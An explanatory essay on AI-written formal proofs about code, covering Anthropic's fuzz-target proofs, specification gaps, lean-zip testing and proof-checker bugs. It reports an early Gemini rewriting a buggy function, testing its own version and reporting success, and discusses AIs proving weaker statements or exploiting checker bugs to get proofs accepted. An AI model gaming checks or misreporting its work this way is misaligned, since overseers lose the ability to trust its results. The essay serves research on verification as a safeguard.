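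The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to some part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests, which try as many inputs as time allows, into theorems stating that no input within the limit will make the program fail.

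EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 test programs across the 123 libraries. The proofs show that, for every input under 64 MB, each compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers put in the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 100 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

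The theorems apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and assume a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. Each program runs as a single thread and includes all the library code it needs. The proofs do not cover larger inputs, or parts of a library that the test never reaches. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they also do not cover problems with multithreading, libraries loaded while the program runs, or hardware that malfunctions.

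Not crashing is also a much weaker requirement than being correct. A library that misread every file would satisfy the theorem as long as it exited normally. DeepSeek's vote predictor, for example, was faulty but never crashed.

The weak requirement also made the project possible on this scale. People had already written the fuzz tests, so nobody had to work out a full specification for each library. The proofs are about compiled code, which avoided the need to rewrite the libraries in Lean or another verification language. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

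OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude wrote patches for them, so some of the proofs apply to corrected versions of the code. There were also targets that Claude could not prove, so the figure of 123 is not a success rate. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the unproved targets and the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

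Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how standard Python behaves. To check the description, the team ran 1.7 million random programs through both the interpreter and standard Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. The interpreter is closest to what GasStationManager wants, since an AI wrote new code and proved it correct. But standard Python already existed to compare it with, and most new software has no such reference.

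### What would show that verified code can keep pace

GasStationManager worried that people would choose unverified tools if those solved more problems. We cannot use the vericoding benchmark to predict whether this will happen, because it supplies a finished specification and has no unverified programs for comparison. Even a score of 100% would not account for the effort of deciding what the program should do. The Anthropic project shows that AI can prove a simple property of a great deal of existing code, but it does not measure how much slower or more expensive it is to build new software this way.

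Researchers could answer the question by giving the same model several hundred ordinary software requests, in plain English, under two conditions. In the first, the model would deliver code with whatever tests it chose. In the second, it would also have to deliver a proof, and a person would have to approve the specification. The researchers would compare how many requests the model completed under each condition and how much money and time this took, including the hours people spent on specifications. They would also count the bugs found later. The projects should run for months, since every new feature may require changes to the specification and the proof.

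If the verified projects completed nearly as many requests for, say, 20% more money and time, many companies would probably accept the extra cost for fewer bugs. If they cost five times as much, most would not, except for software where failures are very expensive. It would also be important to repeat the comparison with newer models, because AI is getting better at writing unverified code too. GasStationManager's worry would be justified if the gap stayed wide even as proofs became cheap. The likely cause would then be the human time spent on specifications.

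## What a proof about code leaves uncovered: objections and replies

Even if proofs took no effort to produce, each one would cover only what its specification requires, under the assumptions its author made. Max von Hippel and Quinn Dougherty, who build benchmarks for AI-written proofs, made this point in 2026 when they argued against the idea that formally verified code must be good code. They cite GasStationManager's work and see the appeal of a check that takes little effort and protects people from an AI's mistakes, but they worry that people will misunderstand what the check proves.

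### Specifications that miss what people want

Ideally, a person would read a short description of what a program should do and leave the proof to the machine. Von Hippel and Dougherty doubt that this is always possible, however intelligent the model. A slip in one definition can make a theorem trivially true. For example, an AI might translate a Python program into Lean and prove that the two behave alike, but only assuming that the program finishes. The theorem is useless if the program loops forever. An AI may also prove a simpler program correct instead of the one it was given. Von Hippel and Dougherty gave an early version of Gemini a sorting function with a deliberate bug and asked for a property-based test. Gemini rewrote the function without the bug, tested its own version and reported that it had passed.

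GasStationManager's workflow avoids translation because the AI writes the program in Lean. This doesn't help people whose software is already in another language. A tool called Aeneas automatically translates Rust programs into Lean, and according to the Lean project, Microsoft's engineers use it to verify the company's main cryptographic library. These engineers have to trust Aeneas to preserve the program's meaning.

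Weak specifications are a problem in any language. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 34 of the 350 problems (about 10%) in VERINA and CLEVER, two leading sets of Lean programming problems. In 28 of these, 8% of the total, the specification was too weak, so a wrong program could have passed with a valid proof. People had curated VERINA's specifications by hand, whereas a language model wrote the faulty theorems in FVAPPS.

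One of their examples shows how easily this happens. The task is to decide whether a list of numbers was sorted and then rotated, as 3, 4, 1, 2 was. A draft specification requires that if the program answers "true", the list really is sorted and rotated. A program that always answers "false" meets this requirement. Feng and colleagues' method tests the specification on sample inputs before anyone writes the program. For the list 1, 2, 3, where the right answer is "true", it checks that:

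1. the list is an input the specification allows;
2. the answer "true" meets the specification;
3. no other answer does.

The draft fails the third check because it also accepts "false". Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes the draft. GasStationManager's FormalizeWithTest has no equivalent of this check, which is quick to run. Feng and colleagues found 13 of VERINA's faults in nine minutes of testing on a laptop, while using an AI prover to compare specifications took about eight hours.

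The third check works only when each input has a single right answer, and all the checks depend on good examples. Feng and colleagues also had an AI write specifications for 188 of VERINA's problems. Two were stricter than necessary and three were wrong. The three wrong ones passed the tests because the AI had also written the examples, which fit its mistaken conditions. *AuXSpec* (2026) gives further evidence of shared mistakes. Each of its problems has two versions of the specification and a theorem that they agree. Experts reviewed 300 problems and found nine in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

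These results complicate GasStationManager's view that humans should own the specification. The AI's specifications departed from the problem in five cases out of 188, whereas VERINA's own had 16 faults in 189. People may therefore write worse specifications than an AI does, at least for small, clearly described tasks. But somebody still has to decide what the program is for, and *Asking the Right Question* suggests that people may be unable to delegate that decision. A sensible division of labour would be for the AI to draft and test the specification while the human owner reviews examples of what the specification accepts and rejects.

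In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, offers another way to make specifications easier. A slow program that is obviously right can serve as the specification for a fast one, as unpruned game search does for alpha-beta pruning. He also asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system. A public specification does not settle who decides, but it lets people see and dispute a choice that would otherwise be hidden in code.

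### Dangers outside the computer

Even a specification that captures exactly what its owner wants can leave out most of what could go wrong. In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that neither Tegmark and Omohundro's plan nor the 2024 framework would soon give strong guarantees against the major AI threats. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after its engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, but one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect code would still leave about four-fifths of it.

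Dickson argued that biology is harder still, because proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Such a prediction would also need accurate data about the body, and researchers had spent years mapping a millionth of one brain. Dickson did not expect human-level AI to close these gaps quickly, since human experts had spent decades on them.

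In reply, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, rather than having to verify the ones they already have. He also argued that they can prove some properties of a system without simulating it. For example, the total energy of a weight on an ideal spring provably never changes, which limits how far the weight can ever swing. His main aim was infrastructure that withstands attacks by AI, such as software without security holes and hardware that does not leak cryptographic keys.

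Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers to make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an approved authority. The proof would then cover only the signature check, which is much easier to verify than a claim about human biology. But the machine would still make a dangerous sequence if the authority signed it by mistake, so this guarantees less than the proposal in his 2023 paper with Tegmark, where the AI that designs molecules has to prove each design safe for humans.

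Omohundro also conceded that an adversary might break the assumptions behind a proof. Engineers have good models of steel beams, for instance, but someone could tamper with the steel during manufacture. He wanted formal models to include such weaknesses. This helps with weaknesses that engineers know about, but a more capable AI might find others.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* takes an intermediate position, proposing that a car's safety case be built in layers. The bottom layer is a verified operating-system kernel. Engineers use ordinary reliability methods to estimate how often the sensors fail. A neural network does the driving, but a simple verified program blocks any action that would break Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules. The guarantee is that the car will not cause an accident as long as the sensors work and other road users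 behave as the rules assume, though a reckless driver could still hit it.

The words in brackets came from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who objected that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a perception system would need an exact measure of its uncertainty about things it has never encountered, such as a new kind of scooter. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far people can shrink the assumptions. Another commenter thought the assumptions in the car example were far too large, since the rules deal with pedestrians mainly by assuming that pedestrians follow the rules too. That seems a fair criticism of the example, but it was possible because the assumptions had been listed.

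Most of Dickson's argument applies only to the wider programmes, since a theorem like the vote predictor's is not about the outside world. Dickson himself recommended more work on verifying code, because AI systems may soon run power plants and water treatment.

His last objection does apply to verified code. Someone who receives a proof about a machine still has to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them. A user who compiles a verified program at home can be fairly sure of this, but a user of a website cannot tell which program the company's server is running.

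A participant in the same debate raised another problem for verified code. A program might send ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Proving that a program can't harm any other system would require a model of every system it might contact, whereas proving that it resists attack requires a model of the program itself and of what attackers can do. This is a serious gap in GasStationManager's defence against an AI that writes harmful code. It doesn't affect programs that only calculate an answer, but many programs do more than that.

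### Programs that read, write and run

Srinivas thought GasStationManager's 2024 proposal contradicted itself because it promised useful programs but, for the sake of the proofs, called for pure functions, which only turn inputs into outputs. Srinivas had pointed out that most useful programs read files or send messages.

GasStationManager called this a fair point and offered an answer they described as partial and non-expert. Lean marks code that interacts with the outside world with a special type, IO, which keeps it separate from the pure code. If a machine could verify all the pure parts, and the rest were small enough to check by hand, GasStationManager might be willing to trust the whole program. This leaves the reviewer less to check, but the code without a proof is also the most dangerous, because it can do things a pure sorting function can't, such as delete files.

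Proofs can cover some of this code as well. In a small test language defined in Lean, a program reads a number into b, copies it to a, and then repeatedly doubles a and subtracts b. The specification requires that a end up equal to the number read, that memory be unchanged, and that the program have read exactly one input. The proof covers every possible input from outside. Proving this was slow with Lean's standard tools, because the time needed grew faster than the length of the program. Lean's developers have since built a faster framework that handles a thousand repetitions.

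Real databases and clocks are harder to describe. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) used AI to turn property-based tests from ordinary Python projects into Lean theorems. It represented a database or clock as an unknown component and required each theorem to hold however that component behaves. This approach cannot express properties that depend on timing, memory use or the order of events. The system produced usable theorems for only 35% of the tests, and in 41% of the resulting problems the function itself was a placeholder.

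A test of lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of the zlib compression library, shows where faults can remain. The main theorem of lean-zip states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude searched the code for flaws. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, trying more than 105 million inputs.

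They found no memory faults in the verified code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. A fix from Lean's developers was pending when the account appeared. They also found that a malformed archive could make lean-zip run out of memory and crash, because of a fault in the code that reads archive files. Nobody had proved anything about that code. The account compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which Yang and colleagues found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps.

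The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but Lean itself may explain much of it, because the language prevents most memory errors in any program written in it. Claude's own assessment credited Lean's type system. The main theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas attackers send files made by other means. The theorem would hold even for a "compressor" that left its data unchanged. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which is better evidence that it does not do this.

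The experiment partly supports GasStationManager's answer. A careful reader might have caught the archive fault, since the standard unzip program handles such files properly. But nobody would have found the runtime fault by reading lean-zip, however small its unproved part was. The lean-zip results support Kim's (2026) recommendation, in a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, to both prove a property and test it on the real system.

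### Errors in the proof checker

The checker itself might have a bug that lets it accept a false proof. If it accepts one proof of a contradiction, any statement can be derived, including that a harmful program is safe. An AI trained to get its proofs accepted would be rewarded for finding such a bug, so one that mathematicians might never run into could become important. Von Hippel and Dougherty counted 83 reports of such bugs in Agda, another proof assistant, of which nine were still open.

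Researchers found faults in Lean in 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes one that was not in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed within five days.

Lean's defence is to keep the part that people must trust small. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, a few thousand lines of code should be enough to check every step of a proof, few enough for people to audit in full. De Moura also wants the checker to be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI. If two independent checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug.

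This answer is strong for the kernel, but other parts also have to work. Dougherty and colleagues call Lean a "(nearly) perfect oracle" but note that an AI can also get a proof accepted by changing the statement to be proved, which SafeVerify is meant to prevent. Extra kernels would not have caught the runtime fault either, because kernels check proofs and do not run the finished program. SampCert, the verified noise generator that Amazon uses, avoids Lean's compiler by extracting the program with a custom tool, which Amazon has to trust instead.

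### What would settle the disputes

None of these critics wants to abandon verified code. Von Hippel and Dougherty work on it themselves for AI security. They think the most promising route is to help people express and check what they want, make proof checkers tougher, and improve AI provers. This is close to GasStationManager's programme, so much of the disagreement is about how much confidence a finished proof deserves.

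Researchers could measure this for specifications by asking people to approve specifications for ordinary programs, then having a capable AI try to write harmful or useless programs that meet them. If the AI often succeeded, even after the kind of testing that Feng and colleagues propose, human ownership of specifications would be a weak defence. If it rarely succeeded, von Hippel and Dougherty's concern would matter much less in practice.

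Resolving the dispute about the physical world requires evidence from machines in use. The makers of a verified car or DNA synthesiser could publish every assumption behind its proof, and investigators could record which assumption failed in each accident. Dickson's pessimism would look justified if serious accidents kept having causes that the published assumptions didn't cover. A long record without such accidents would support Omohundro, though it would be weak evidence of safety against an adversary more capable than any the machine had faced.

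One could measure how much the proofs add for useful programs by repeating the lean-zip experiment with three versions of the same software: one in C, one in Lean without proofs and one in Lean with them. The testers should look for wrong outputs as well as crashes, and record whether each bug was in the proved part, the unproved part or the runtime. Lean's developers could test the checker by offering a large, permanent reward for a false theorem that gets past SafeVerify and several independent kernels. If well-funded attackers and strong AI systems failed to claim it for years, that would be good reason to trust the checker, and each successful attack would reveal a fault to fix.
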